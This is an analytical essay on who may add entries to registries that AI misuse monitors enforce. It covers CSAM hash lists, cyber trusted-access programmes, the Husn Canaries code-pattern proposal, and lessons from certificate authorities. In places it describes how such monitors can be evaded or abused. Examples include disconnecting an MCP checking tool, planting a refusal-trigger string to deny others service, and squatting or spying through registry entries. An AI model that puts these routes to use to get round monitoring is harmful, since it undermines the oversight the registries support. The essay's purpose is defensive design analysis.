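# Who may add entries to the registries that AI misuse monitors enforce

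## What the registries are and who takes part

A misuse monitor is an automated system that looks for prohibited use by checking what people ask of an AI model, what the model produces, or who holds the account. A classifier, which is a trained model that scores how dangerous a request looks, does much of this work. The monitor also compares uploaded images, code or accounts with a list, and a match triggers an action. The list is a registry, and each item in it, together with the action it triggers, is an entry. A block entry makes the monitor stop or report something, and a permission entry makes it allow something it would otherwise stop.

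Suppose a freelance developer opens a client's project in an AI coding assistant and asks for help with the payments module. The assistant refuses and displays a message that Acme Corporation has classified this code as sensitive, with an address for complaints. The developer has never dealt with Acme. Perhaps the client stole the code, perhaps both companies copied the same public library, or perhaps somebody registered a pattern that Acme had no right to register. The developer can't tell which. *Husn Canaries* (Hussein and Samy, 2025), a proposal from the security firm IOActive, describes a prototype that displays nearly the same message.

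Acme is the contributor, the party that may add entries. The operator runs the registry and sets its rules. The company behind the coding assistant is the enforcer, because it acts on the match, and the developer is the affected user. The story has no auditor, an outside party that checks whether the entries are right and whether everyone else follows the rules. One organisation often holds several of these roles.

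The argument for sharing such lists is that misusers move around. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that someone banned by one provider can go to another, or spread the work over several models so that no single provider sees enough of it. This is a good argument for pooling warnings, but it leaves open who should be able to issue them, and existing lists differ a lot on this.

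### Known harmful items

The busiest registries list images and videos of child sexual abuse. They hold hashes, which are short strings computed from the files, so a company can recognise a known picture without keeping a copy. A perceptual hash still matches after somebody resizes or compresses the picture.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had 3,224,085 hashes on its list at the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. Its assessors view every image before its hash is added, including those from the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database, and a separate team reviews their grading. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, hosts a second list. World Childhood Foundation's *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* names three specialist contributors to it: NCMEC, the IWF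 and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

NCMEC also runs Take It Down, where anyone who appears in a nude or sexual image taken before they turned 18 can add its hash, from anywhere in the world and without giving a name. The image stays on the person's device and NCMEC receives only the hash, so it cannot look at the picture to see whether the entry is true. This design makes sense, because a teenager facing blackmail might well not use a service that asked for the photograph. But it means that only the enforcer can check the content, and only once a matching file turns up. Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* reports that NCMEC received more than 166,000 hashes this way in 2024.

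AI companies enforce both kinds of list. Park (2024), then OpenAI's policy head for the US and Canada, told two senators that the company checked every image uploaded to any of its products against the Take It Down hashes, except for customers exempted under strict conditions. So an anonymous entry could take effect across the products of one of the largest AI companies. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) lists two other sources of hashes, the company's own child safety team and a vetted library from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection software. OpenAI reports child abuse material to NCMEC and immediately bans the account involved.

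Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Hash matching, which looks files up in a registry of known material, produced 12,614 of them, or about 84%. A classifier for new material produced 2,018.

It is harder to say which AI companies use which list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere joined the IWF in 2025, according to IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. IWF (2025) announced that the image-model developer Black Forest Labs joined in March of that year and gained access to the hash list. But joining is weak evidence of use, because the IWF had more than 200 members and only 54 subscribed to its hash lists that year.

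An enforcer can check a contributor's entries before acting on them. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* describes staff or systems reviewing every hash from NCMEC, the IWF and others before Google's detection systems use it. A start-up is unlikely to be able to do this. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to three NCMEC lists and to Image Intercept, an IWF matching service that small companies can install with little technical skill. A company that uses the service without checking the entries is relying on the IWF's judgement.

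Lists of dangerous DNA sequences are the nearest biological counterpart, though they are enforced by companies that make DNA to order rather than by AI providers. *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, by Able, Alexanian and colleagues, describes the usual method, in which software compares an order with a database of controlled pathogens and toxins and flags similar sequences. Governments strongly influence what counts as controlled through export-control lists such as those of the Australia Group, but knowing that a virus is controlled still leaves much to judgement about which stretches of DNA should be flagged. According to *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026), the field had no agreed standard for recognising such sequences, so two careful companies could disagree about the same order.

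DNA screening has something like an auditor. Since August 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, has supplied monthly test sets through three partner organisations. Each set holds 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should raise a flag, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. DNA companies can label the sequences and get a score.

### Protected items

A registry of protected code would let a company list distinctive patterns from its own software and have AI providers watch for them. This kind of registry is only a proposal. Husn Canaries exists as a prototype connected to Anthropic's coding tool, and Hussein and Samy name no provider that has adopted it. The proposal matters because its contributors would be ordinary companies with a commercial stake in what gets blocked, and unlike the IWF, they might want to interrupt a competitor's work.

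### Actors

Actor entries name accounts or groups. Companies use them daily in their own work, but their use between companies is much less visible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that learns of misuse from its own detection tools, enforcement staff, public sources and outside intelligence partners, then investigates and bans the accounts. One Anthropic dataset covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company also gives groups internal labels. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), GTG-20006 is an espionage operation whose activity fits public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard.

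An outside tip can start an investigation, but Anthropic decides whether to ban the user. It shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it sees fit. The large American developers have also signed a sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though the Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear. None of these accounts describes one company's ban taking effect automatically at another. A shared actor registry, meaning a list that several companies' monitors enforce, therefore looks more like a plausible next step than something that already exists.

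### Permissions

Monitors often cannot tell from a request alone whether someone is testing a system's defences or attacking it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code blocked a request and linked to an application form. Approval for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" arrived a few days after registration. That approval is a permission entry. Anthropic and OpenAI now grant permission entries at scale through trusted-access programmes, which relax some cyber safeguards for people and organisations they have verified.

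Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, as of October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters, who find flaws for rewards.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access covers attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government.

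Anthropic makes every entry itself, but outside bodies can influence which firms it adds. A firm that tests other companies' defences can support a Red Team application with any one of four credentials: authority to issue the official identifiers for software flaws, full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or an accreditation such as CREST. None of these guarantees approval, but the people who decide on FIRST membership now have some influence over who gets a less restricted Claude, though they probably didn't ask for it.

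OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak Access and has a Blue and a Red tier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those banks use, and that they need a physical security key. If an account is still ineligible after verification, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

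Both programmes are in operation, and each governs access only to its own company's models. If a customer has two accounts set up as separate organisations, Anthropic's approval for one does not carry over to the other. So today's permission lists are private registries that rely on public credentials, and a shared registry would be new.

### Two directions of error

A false block entry harms a legitimate user, whether through an irritating refusal or something much worse. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child abuse images. Google suspended his accounts, and he could not get back into them for months. The images were real, so this was not a false entry, whatever flagged the files. But the case shows how badly a match can harm someone who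 has done nothing wrong, and a false entry could do the same harm to someone who had no abusive images at all.

Actor entries can name the wrong party when attackers use stolen credentials. In one operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, attackers stole a company's AI access key and used it to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. A shared entry against that account would have named the company whose key was stolen.

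A false permission entry lets an impostor through. This can happen when verification fails. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts the fault had affected, without saying whether any of them belonged to an impostor. An attacker may also have genuine credentials. The same Anthropic report describes an attacker who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Nothing suggests that this person applied for trusted access, but Anthropic's reviewers may consider an applicant's bug bounty profile, and this attacker's could have been authentic.

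The two errors also differ in who notices them. A wrongly blocked user sees the refusal and may complain, but an impostor with a permission has every reason to keep quiet, so a registry that measures its quality by counting complaints will mostly miss false permissions. Demanding more proof also has opposite effects on access for the two kinds of entry. For permissions, it keeps out more impostors but makes more honest applicants wait. For blocks, it reduces wrongful refusals of honest users but lets more harmful material circulate while the operator checks.

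### Certificates, certificate authorities and root programs

The web has the longest record of dealing with false permissions. When a browser connects to a bank over a café's wifi, it has to check that the machine at the other end represents the bank's domain and not someone who controls the wifi. The site sends a certificate, a small file containing the domain name, a public cryptographic key and the digital signature of the organisation that issued it, called a certificate authority (CA). By signing the certificate, the CA vouches that the key belongs to the domain. The site then signs fresh data with the matching private key. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but can't sign the fresh data without the private key.

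This raises the question of which authorities deserve trust, which the makers of browsers and operating systems decide. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program to choose the authorities whose certificates their software accepts. They ship the resulting list with the software, and most people never look at it.

The browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the address, that the certificate is in date, and that its signature leads back to an authority on the list. It does not ordinarily check whether the domain's owner chose that authority. If a bank buys all its certificates from one supplier, the browser will also accept a certificate for the bank's domain from a trusted authority the bank has never heard of. Technical limits can confine an authority to particular domains, but most public authorities have none. Every domain is therefore exposed to the least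 reliable authority on the list. Suppose there are 50 authorities and each independently has a 1% chance per year of issuing a false certificate. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any registry in which each contributor's entries can cover anything and take effect everywhere.

A certificate works much like a permission entry, because the browser connects with it and warns or refuses without it. Lessons from the web therefore apply fairly directly to trusted-access programmes but need adjusting for block entries. Removal is the clearest example. When a root program distrusts an authority, browsers go back to refusing its certificates, and honest sites need new ones. When a registry drops a contributor of block entries and deletes what it added, monitors go back to allowing that material,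 and genuine abuse images pass until somebody lists them again. Openness also helps domain owners, who can search for false certificates in transparency logs (public records that nobody can quietly edit), but a thief could use a public list of code patterns to see which lines to delete.

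## From registration to blocked request: the Husn Canaries design

In Husn Canaries, Hussein and Samy accept that a registry of code patterns must be hidden from thieves if it is to catch them, and that it must apply to people who never agreed to its rules. (Husn is Arabic for fortress, and a canary here is a piece of text that raises an alarm when it turns up somewhere unexpected.) They start from the problem that a company loses track of its source code once somebody copies it elsewhere. Software on employees' laptops can stop them from pasting code into a chatbot, but it can't detect a contractor who kept a copy after the job ended, or an intruder who stole the code and wants an AI model to look for weak points in it. Anyone who wants a cloud model to analyse the code has to send it to an AI provider, so the proposal puts the check at the provider.

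### How a pattern takes effect

Acme first registers patterns that its code already contains or that it plants there. Hussein and Samy give a sample registration with six patterns. One covers function names that begin with `acme_internal_`, and another covers an entire piece of encryption code. A third is a honeypot, `__ACME_CANARY_7f3a9b2e__`, which looks like ordinary code but does nothing, so its appearance outside Acme strongly suggests copying. Acme attaches an action to each pattern.

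The AI provider calls the Husn service at two points: when it first reads in a project, and when a user opens a file or asks about the code. It sends the code in pieces, or sends fingerprints, which are hashes of the code and reveal less of it. Each piece comes with the provider's name, a pseudonymous identifier for the user or workspace, the file path and the repository name. The service compares the piece with the patterns of every participating organisation and returns one of four decisions:

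- Clear: the session continues as normal. Acme can also choose this action for patterns that it registers only to gather statistics.
- Notify: the session continues, perhaps with a banner, and Acme receives an alert.
- Require approval: the session pauses until an authorised reviewer approves or refuses.
- Block: the provider refuses to analyse the code and displays a message.

Acme gets its alerts on a dashboard or through a service such as Slack. Each alert includes the matched pattern, the file path, the time and the workspace identifier.

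Each entry applies to everyone who uses a participating provider, so Acme's patterns are not limited to Acme's own staff. This is deliberate, because a thief would use a personal account.

### The prototype

Hussein and Samy's prototype, which works with Claude Code, consists of a server that passes files on for checking, a database of organisations and patterns, a demonstration project containing honeypots, and a dashboard. Organisations use the dashboard to register themselves, collect their credentials and define their patterns. The description includes no step for checking that a pattern belongs to the organisation registering it.

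In the demonstration, Claude Code opened the project, the honeypots matched, alerts appeared soon afterwards, and a block stopped further analysis in the middle of the session. This shows that the parts can be connected, but it is weak evidence about anything else, since the researchers wrote both the patterns and the project that contained them. They report no error rate, no trial on unrelated code, no conflict between two organisations' patterns, and no attempt to register patterns belonging to someone else.

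The prototype also didn't test the design's main selling point, which is that the provider's own servers would run the check whatever the model did. Two outside researchers could hardly install that at Anthropic. The prototype instead used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), the specification current at the time, tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can decide from context when to call them. So Claude had to call the checking tool and then follow the instruction to stop, and a user could presumably escape the check by disconnecting the tool.

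As of early December 2026, almost eleven months after Hussein and Samy publicised Husn Canaries, no AI provider has announced that it uses the system. A secret deployment is possible but unlikely, because customers would need to know about the registry to put patterns in it. The white paper argues that providers will want the system because large customers will ask for it, it reduces legal risk, and it takes only a few calls to the service. The paper leaves out a drawback that could matter more, which is that when a pattern is wrong, the provider interrupts its own customer on behalf of an organisation that may not be a customer at all, and must then deal with the complaint.

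### What each action gives a hostile contributor

Suppose the contributor is a competitor or someone with a grudge, and has registered a pattern that occurs in other people's code.

A contributor can use a block entry to deny service to strangers. In the prototype, one matching line was enough to block AI help with the whole project, not just the file that contained it. If that line comes from a popular open-source library, the entry affects every project that includes the library. The contributor could also try to get a line of its own accepted into the library and then register it. Planted text is a known way to stop an AI model. Claude had a documented test string, now deprecated, that made it refuse, and the security researcher Frichette describes how placing that string in other people's content could deny them service.

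A fraudster could also exploit the message shown with a block. It appears inside a tool the user trusts, carries a company's name, and gives an address for requesting an exception. Someone who controlled the wording could collect names, employers and explanations from blocked users. The prototype's message begins with "Your organization", although the design is meant largely to catch people who work elsewhere.

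"Require approval" gives the contributor control over a stranger's session, even though it looks milder than a block. A blocked developer knows to switch to another tool, while a paused developer waits for as long as the contributor chooses. The contributor can approve some people and refuse others, ask what the project is before answering, or never answer. Hussein and Samy set no deadline for a reply. If a start-up needed sign-off from a larger rival in the week before a product launch, even an honest rival would have little reason to hurry.

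"Notify" is the best action for spying because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Each alert reveals that someone gave an AI model code containing the pattern, and when. The workspace identifier is a pseudonym, but file paths can reveal clients and unreleased products, because people name folders after them. If the identifier stays the same across alerts, the contributor can follow a workspace for months. A database company could register function names from a competitor's public code and learn how many workspaces are building on the competitor's product. A banner would show the user that something had matched, but users who see many harmless banners will probably stop reading them.

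"Clear" gives the contributor the least, but its purpose includes analytics. If the contributor can see them, it gets counts of other people's activity, and those people don't see a warning banner. An operator that reviews block entries carefully but approves the rest with little scrutiny would miss much of the risk.

### Patterns that match too much

A contributor can cause most of this harm without intending any. Two of the six patterns in Hussein and Samy's sample contain nothing specific to Acme. One triggers a notification for any variable whose name begins with `PROPRIETARY_`. The other, `*.secrets.yaml`, blocks any file whose name ends that way, and many teams could name a password file like that. That rule is sensible for Acme's own staff, since nobody should paste passwords into a chatbot, but in a shared registry it would also block people outside Acme, in Acme's name.

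The advice on choosing patterns has similar problems. It suggests using software to find strings that are distinctive, widespread in the company's code and likely to survive rewriting, such as public APIs and fixed error messages. A public API is a set of commands that a company publishes for other people's programs to use, so its names are bound to appear in customers' code. Users who don't understand an error message will paste it into an AI assistant. The advice also suggests registering copyright headers to measure how much a company's own teams use AI. If the company publishes any open-source code, the same headers are in the files of everyone who copied it, so the measurement includes their AI use.

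Even a well-chosen pattern will produce errors at this scale. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a pattern matches one unrelated submission in a million, and that participating providers together check a billion submissions a day:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 false matches a day

Suppose Acme's pattern wrongly matches one in a million submissions. At a billion submissions a day, it would produce 1,000 false matches daily. If ten submissions a day really contain Acme's stolen code, only 10 of the 1,010 matches, about 1%, would be right. Acme could easily miss this problem in testing. If it tried the pattern on 100,000 unrelated files, and these were as likely to match as submissions, it would have about a 90% chance of finding no false matches. A registry with 100,000 such patterns would produce 100 million false matches a day, or one for every ten submissions.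 The real rate could be far lower or higher, and Hussein and Samy give no measurement that would narrow it down.

One of Anthropic's own rules has matched too broadly. Arthur's *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* describes how, in April 2026, some Claude Code requests moved from the user's subscription to extra, metered billing. The trigger was the text "HERMES.md" in a recent commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a change. The lower-case version and "HERMES.txt" had no effect. One user lost $200.98 in credits while the dashboard showed 86% of the weekly allowance unused. The error message mentioned only a lack of extra usage, so the user had to find the cause by testing commit messages and working by elimination.

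MindStudio, a software vendor, quotes an Anthropic employee who called this a bug in the detection of third-party tools and promised refunds and a month's credit. The rule concerned billing, and no outside contributor was involved, so it isn't an example of a false registry entry. But a customer tracked down the trigger, even though Anthropic could read its own rule. A provider would have a harder time diagnosing a secret pattern that a stranger wrote.

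### When two patterns overlap

Two honest organisations can register overlapping patterns. If one registers `ledger_core` and another registers `ledger_core_sync`, a file that contains the longer name matches both. Hussein and Samy point out that the provider can't explain the conflict without revealing one customer's secret pattern to another. They leave the solution open. Different providers might use a fixed rule to break ties, send a warning that names no organisation, or make their alerts vaguer.

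The choice matters a lot when a contributor is hostile. If the strictest action wins, a stranger's block overrides the rightful owner's decision to allow AI use. If the earliest entry wins, people have a reason to register other companies' names before those companies do. If a conflict suspends enforcement, someone with stolen code could register an overlapping pattern and switch off the owner's alarm. Keeping the list secret makes this harder, but a thief who has the code can guess which parts of it are distinctive. Probably no tie-breaking rule would be safe without some evidence of who owns the pattern.

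Each organisation's patterns could apply only to its own accounts. Hussein and Samy mention a version of this idea as a way to reduce interference between organisations. Strict scoping would prevent most of the harm to strangers, including the `.secrets.yaml` problem, but it would also miss the contractor and the thief, whose accounts Acme doesn't control. As a compromise, ordinary patterns could act only on the contributor's own staff, while planted honeypots could also act on strangers, who would rarely have an innocent reason to trigger them unless the contributor had published them.

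### Squatting

Squatting means registering a name or pattern that belongs to someone else. Anyone can find distinctive names in public code, and someone who steals private code can find them there too. An intruder who copied a company's code and registered its patterns before the company did might receive an alert whenever the company's own developers used AI on that code.

Hussein and Samy's brief answer is that patterns are "evaluated in combination and in context", and that the system considers rarity and provenance, among other features, to separate genuine ownership from accidental or adversarial reuse. They withhold the mechanism and its thresholds. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published thresholds would help people stay just below them, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the mechanism works. The answer is also hard to reconcile with their admission elsewhere in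 the white paper that the current design doesn't prescribe how to resolve conflicts.

The features the paper does name seem better suited to catching mistaken entries than fraudulent ones. A rarity test should catch a common pattern such as `*.secrets.yaml`, but it won't catch a squatter who registers a rival's unusual function name, because that name is rare too. Checking patterns in combination has much the same weakness, since someone who has copied one file can register ten patterns from it. Checking provenance is more promising. For public code, the operator could look at where a name first appeared. Private code would require some other proof of ownership before the entry took effect.

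### How far the safeguards go

Hussein and Samy propose two main protections against false matches. Organisations should start new patterns in notify mode and promote only the reliable ones to block. Providers can also wait for several independent matches before doing anything disruptive.

Starting in notify mode should work fairly well for an honest contributor. The pattern runs against real traffic, so the 1,000 daily false matches in the invented example would show up on the first day, and Acme would probably withdraw or narrow the pattern. Some alerts would be hard to classify, because Acme would have to judge from a file path and a few other details whether a stranger's code is its own.

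The protection is much weaker against a hostile contributor. If the contributor measures its own accuracy, it can report that every match was right and move on to blocking. A contributor that wants to spy can stay in notify mode, which already gives it the information it wants. Two safeguards missing from the proposal would help. The operator could check a sample of matches itself, and alerts during the trial could contain only daily totals, without file paths or workspace identifiers.

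Requiring several matches can greatly reduce false matches if the patterns occur independently. Suppose two patterns each match one unrelated submission in a million. If they are independent, both would match the same submission once in a trillion, which at a billion submissions a day means one false match about every 1,000 days. But names from the same library tend to appear together. If one in ten of the submissions that match the first pattern also match the second, there are still 100 false matches a day. A squatter who takes both patterns from one library can push that fraction close to one. Hussein and Samy suggest requiring different types of pattern, such as a file name and a function name, but a squatter could take both from a single library.

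Hussein and Samy also expect requiring two pattern matches to reduce evasion, which seems wrong if everything else stays the same. Somebody who submits a short excerpt may trigger only one pattern, so the rule will miss more thefts. Hussein and Samy accept that short excerpts can escape detection, that heavily rewritten code remains a problem for future work, and that the system can't reach models running on a user's own machine. Skilled thieves are the most likely to take precautions, while a developer whose project includes a public library has no reason to. If skilled thieves do evade detection, innocent people would make up a growing share of the remaining matches.

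### Two narrower designs

GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, already runs a registry of text patterns from outside companies, but it gives those companies much less power. The patterns describe access tokens, which work like passwords for software and which people sometimes publish by mistake. Under GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, a company that issues tokens applies by email and agrees to terms. It supplies a regular expression (a formula for the token's format) and a test account that lets GitHub generate examples. When the pattern matches public content, GitHub sends the company the token and, usually, the address where it appeared. Anthropic joined in August 2024, according to GitHub (2024), and revokes any Claude tokens that turn up. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) lists Resend as a new partner in July 2026.

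This is close to Husn's notify action. GitHub sends these alerts straight to the company and doesn't show them in the repository's security tab. But they cover only material that anyone could have read, whereas a Husn alert can concern private work. GitHub also recommends that tokens contain a unique prefix, a random string and a checksum (a few characters computed from the rest), which makes accidental matches unlikely. When access requires a pair of credentials, GitHub creates an alert only if both are in the same file. This version of the several-matches rule makes sense because neither credential gives access without the other. GitHub can also block uploads of secrets, but people can bypass the block, which Husn's design doesn't let the affected user do.

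Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, propose a registry for AI providers that almost eliminates accidental matches. A company hides a 128-bit marker in each protected document, computed from the document's identifier and a secret key. With ten million markers in the registry, the chance that a random value matches any of them is at most about 2.9 in 10^32. These markers avoid the problems of overbroad patterns and accidental overlaps, and a squatter can't work out a company's marker by reading its public code. However, a company has to mark its documents before a thief takes them, whereas Husn's patterns can recognise code stolen years earlier.

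A marker shows where a text came from, but it doesn't show that the person using it did anything wrong. A contributor could publish a marked document and get everyone who pasted it into an AI model flagged. The consequences could be severe, because the design allows a lockdown after a single match. In a test with AI-directed ransomware, the filter found a marker in a stolen file and rejected every later request, which stopped the attack before it encrypted anything. A student who had pasted a marked page from a public website would not deserve the same lockdown.

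Raz and colleagues also describe a version in which the provider stores only one public key for each company and accepts any marker that the company has signed. The provider no longer has to update a long list, but the operator has no individual entries to review, so the main safeguard is the decision to accept a company's key. They treat key distribution, the notification process and the legal terms on which providers would cooperate as out of scope, so they do not settle who may register a key.

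## Proving the right to register an entry

Squatting works when a registry accepts a contributor's claim to a name or pattern without checking it. Certificate authorities have the same problem with domain names and have largely automated those checks.

### A random token on the applicant's domain

Suppose a bakery wants a certificate for `bakery.example`. Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, set out a procedure that needs no human help:

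1. The bakery's server creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one, and opens an account with the authority using the public one.
2. The server orders a certificate for `bakery.example`. The authority replies with a random token, which has at least 128 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess it.
3. The server publishes a file at a fixed place on the bakery's website. The file contains the token and a fingerprint of the bakery's public key. Alternatively, the bakery puts a hash of the same text in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.
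4. The authority fetches the file or looks up the DNS record. If the contents are right, it goes on to issue the certificate.

The fingerprint ties the answer to one account. If a fraudster ordered a certificate for the bakery's domain and tricked the bakery's software into publishing the fraudster's token, the software would add the fingerprint of the bakery's own key, so the fraudster's order would still fail.

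This test proves that someone controls a domain, but not who they are. A fraudster who registers `bakery-login.example` will pass. Barnes and colleagues state that for the most common type of certificate, the authority does not need to check anyone's real-world identity. The proof can also become outdated, because the bakery might sell its domain. The CA/Browser Forum (2026), a voluntary body of certificate authorities and software makers, lets an authority rely on a domain check for at most 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 10 days in March 2029. Such short limits are practical only because the check is automatic. In informal tests before the protocol existed, website managers often needed one to three hours to get and install a certificate by hand.

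The Forum's rules also limit how much an applicant can claim at once. An authority must refuse a certificate for `*.co.uk`, which would cover every British company with such an address, unless the applicant proves that it rightfully controls all of `co.uk`. The Husn design has no comparable rule, so a pattern like `*.secrets.yaml` could apply to everyone.

### The same test before an attack

AWS uses nearly the same test to decide which domains its software may attack. AWS Security Agent runs penetration tests, which are attacks on an application to find its weaknesses, and without a check a customer could aim it at a competitor. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* tells customers to put a token in a DNS record or in a file on the web server. A successful check lets the agent test that domain, so it in effect creates a permission entry.

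AWS treats the file as proof of ownership because, it says, only owners and authorised administrators can add one. This is a bit too strong, since an intruder who has broken into the server might also be able to add one. AWS also accepts the file as proof for more names than a certificate authority could. A customer who places the file on `example.com` can test `billing.example.com` without another check. Under the Forum's rules, a file on `example.com` counts only for that exact name, and an applicant who wants to cover the subdomains has to use a different method, such as a DNS record. The difference matters if a company hires a marketing agency to run its main website, because the agency can add files there even though the company may never have meant to give it access to billing.

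Some customers have permission to test a system but can't pass the check. For example, a hospital might hire a security firm to test an application that runs on a supplier's domain. AWS lets these customers open a support case, describe their business use, and explain why they are authorised.

This exception is reasonable, but it needs closer scrutiny than the automatic route because most impostors will end up there. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are impostors. The automatic check passes 95% of the honest applicants and 1% of the impostors. If everyone who fails then asks for manual approval, the support staff will see 495 honest applicants and 99 impostors:

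99 / (495 + 99) ≈ 17%

In this invented example, impostors make up 1% of all applicants but about one in six of the cases staff review by hand. If staff believe just one in ten of those impostors, about ten get through manual review, compared with one through the automatic check. The same pattern holds whenever the automatic check stops a much larger share of impostors than of honest applicants. Improving the automatic check further would barely reduce the number of impostors who get through.

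Certificate authorities have dealt with this mostly by removing exceptions. The Forum has retired the method that relied on a letter of authorisation, along with a catch-all called "any other method". Checks by phone will end in March 2027 and checks by email in March 2028. Authorities also may not hand the domain check to an outside company. OpenAI is similarly strict and does not let support staff override a failed verification.

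A registry of permissions for security testers probably can't go that far, because testers work on other people's systems. It could still have the tester's client place the token, which would settle many cases without support staff having to judge them. For the rest, staff could contact the system's owner using details they found themselves. A letter and phone number from the applicant are weak evidence, since an impostor can supply both.

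### Checking from several places

The token test assumes that the authority's request reaches the real website. Network operators announce which internet addresses they can reach, and other networks largely act on those announcements, so a false announcement can divert traffic. In 2018, Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues showed in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* that such a diversion could defeat domain validation. They diverted traffic for domains they registered for the experiment, answered the authorities' requests from the wrong machine, and obtained certificates from all five leading authorities they tried. They also examined the domains behind 1.8 million certificates and judged 72% of those domains vulnerable to types of diversion that a network anywhere could attempt.

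Their main remedy was to repeat the check from several places on the internet. A diversion often affects only some networks, so a request from Frankfurt might reach the impostor while requests from Tokyo and São Paulo reach the real site. The experiment was a major reason the certificate authority Let's Encrypt started using this method. In *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues describe the practical aim as choosing locations diverse enough for security without slowing certificate issuance much.

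The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) made the method compulsory, with the support of all 22 authorities that voted. The ballot refers to real attacks in which criminals used diverted routes to get certificates and impersonate websites, including incidents at the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer Bridge.

Since 15 June 2026, an authority has had to confirm its own result from at least four remote locations, each at least 500 km from the others. At most one location may fail to confirm the result, and those that confirm it must lie in at least two of the internet's administrative regions. The minimum number of locations rises to five on 15 December 2026.

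To see what the fifth location adds, suppose a diversion has a 30% chance of fooling any given location, and that the locations are independent. With a single check, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time. Under the four-location rule, the attacker has to fool the authority's main location and at least three of the four others:

0.3 × (4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴) ≈ 2.5%

If an attacker must fool at least four of five locations, the figure is about 0.9%. These invented numbers overstate the protection, because nearby networks tend to follow the same routes, so a diversion that fools one will often fool its neighbours. That is presumably why the rules specify distances and regions as well as a number of locations.

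Checking from more locations doesn't help if the diversion affects the whole internet, and the ballot relies on separate routing defences for that. An attacker can also target the servers that answer DNS queries for a domain. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes those servers in its method for measuring security, because a website on a well-protected network can still depend on a DNS server on a weak one. If an intruder controls the website itself, checks from every location will find the intruder's file and pass.

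### Letting the owner choose the authority

A bank that buys all its certificates from one authority is still exposed to mistakes by every other authority. It can reduce this risk by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in DNS that names its supplier. Any other authority that receives an order for the bank's domain must check the record and refuse the order. The CA/Browser Forum made this check compulsory in 2017.

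Owners who have never heard of CAA get no protection from it, because any authority may issue a certificate for a domain that has no CAA record. CAA also relies on the authority, not the browser, to check the record. It will therefore stop a careful authority that a fraudster has fooled, but not one that ignores the record or has lost control of its own systems.

From March 2027, authorities must also obey any restrictions the owner puts in the record on which customer account may order certificates and which validation methods the authority may use. If the bank restricts orders to its own account, a fraudster who fooled its usual authority would also need access to that account.

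A registry of permission entries could use this idea. A hospital could publish a record naming the one firm allowed to test its systems with AI tools, and AI providers would refuse everyone else, even those with convincing paperwork. The idea would be harder to apply to block entries on code, because code has no DNS record where its owner could publish a preference.

### Names that nobody had reserved

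ClawHub, a registry of plugins for AI agents, has an ownership rule but doesn't enforce it consistently. It serves agents including the open-source OpenClaw, and a plugin's name can begin with a scope, such as `@openclaw/`, that is meant to show who published it. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports a review by the security firm Manifold Security. Of the 1,508 plugins in the catalogue, 557 had a scope. Manifold found that unrelated accounts owned 23 plugins under the official scopes, `@openclaw/` and `@clawhub/`, and that all 23 could run code.

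ClawHub's documentation said a scope should match the account that publishes under it. But according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, the official scopes were not reserved for every package already published. A new registry can easily make this mistake if it opens with loose rules to attract contributors, tightens them later, and leaves the old entries in place, where they look as official as entries that passed the check.

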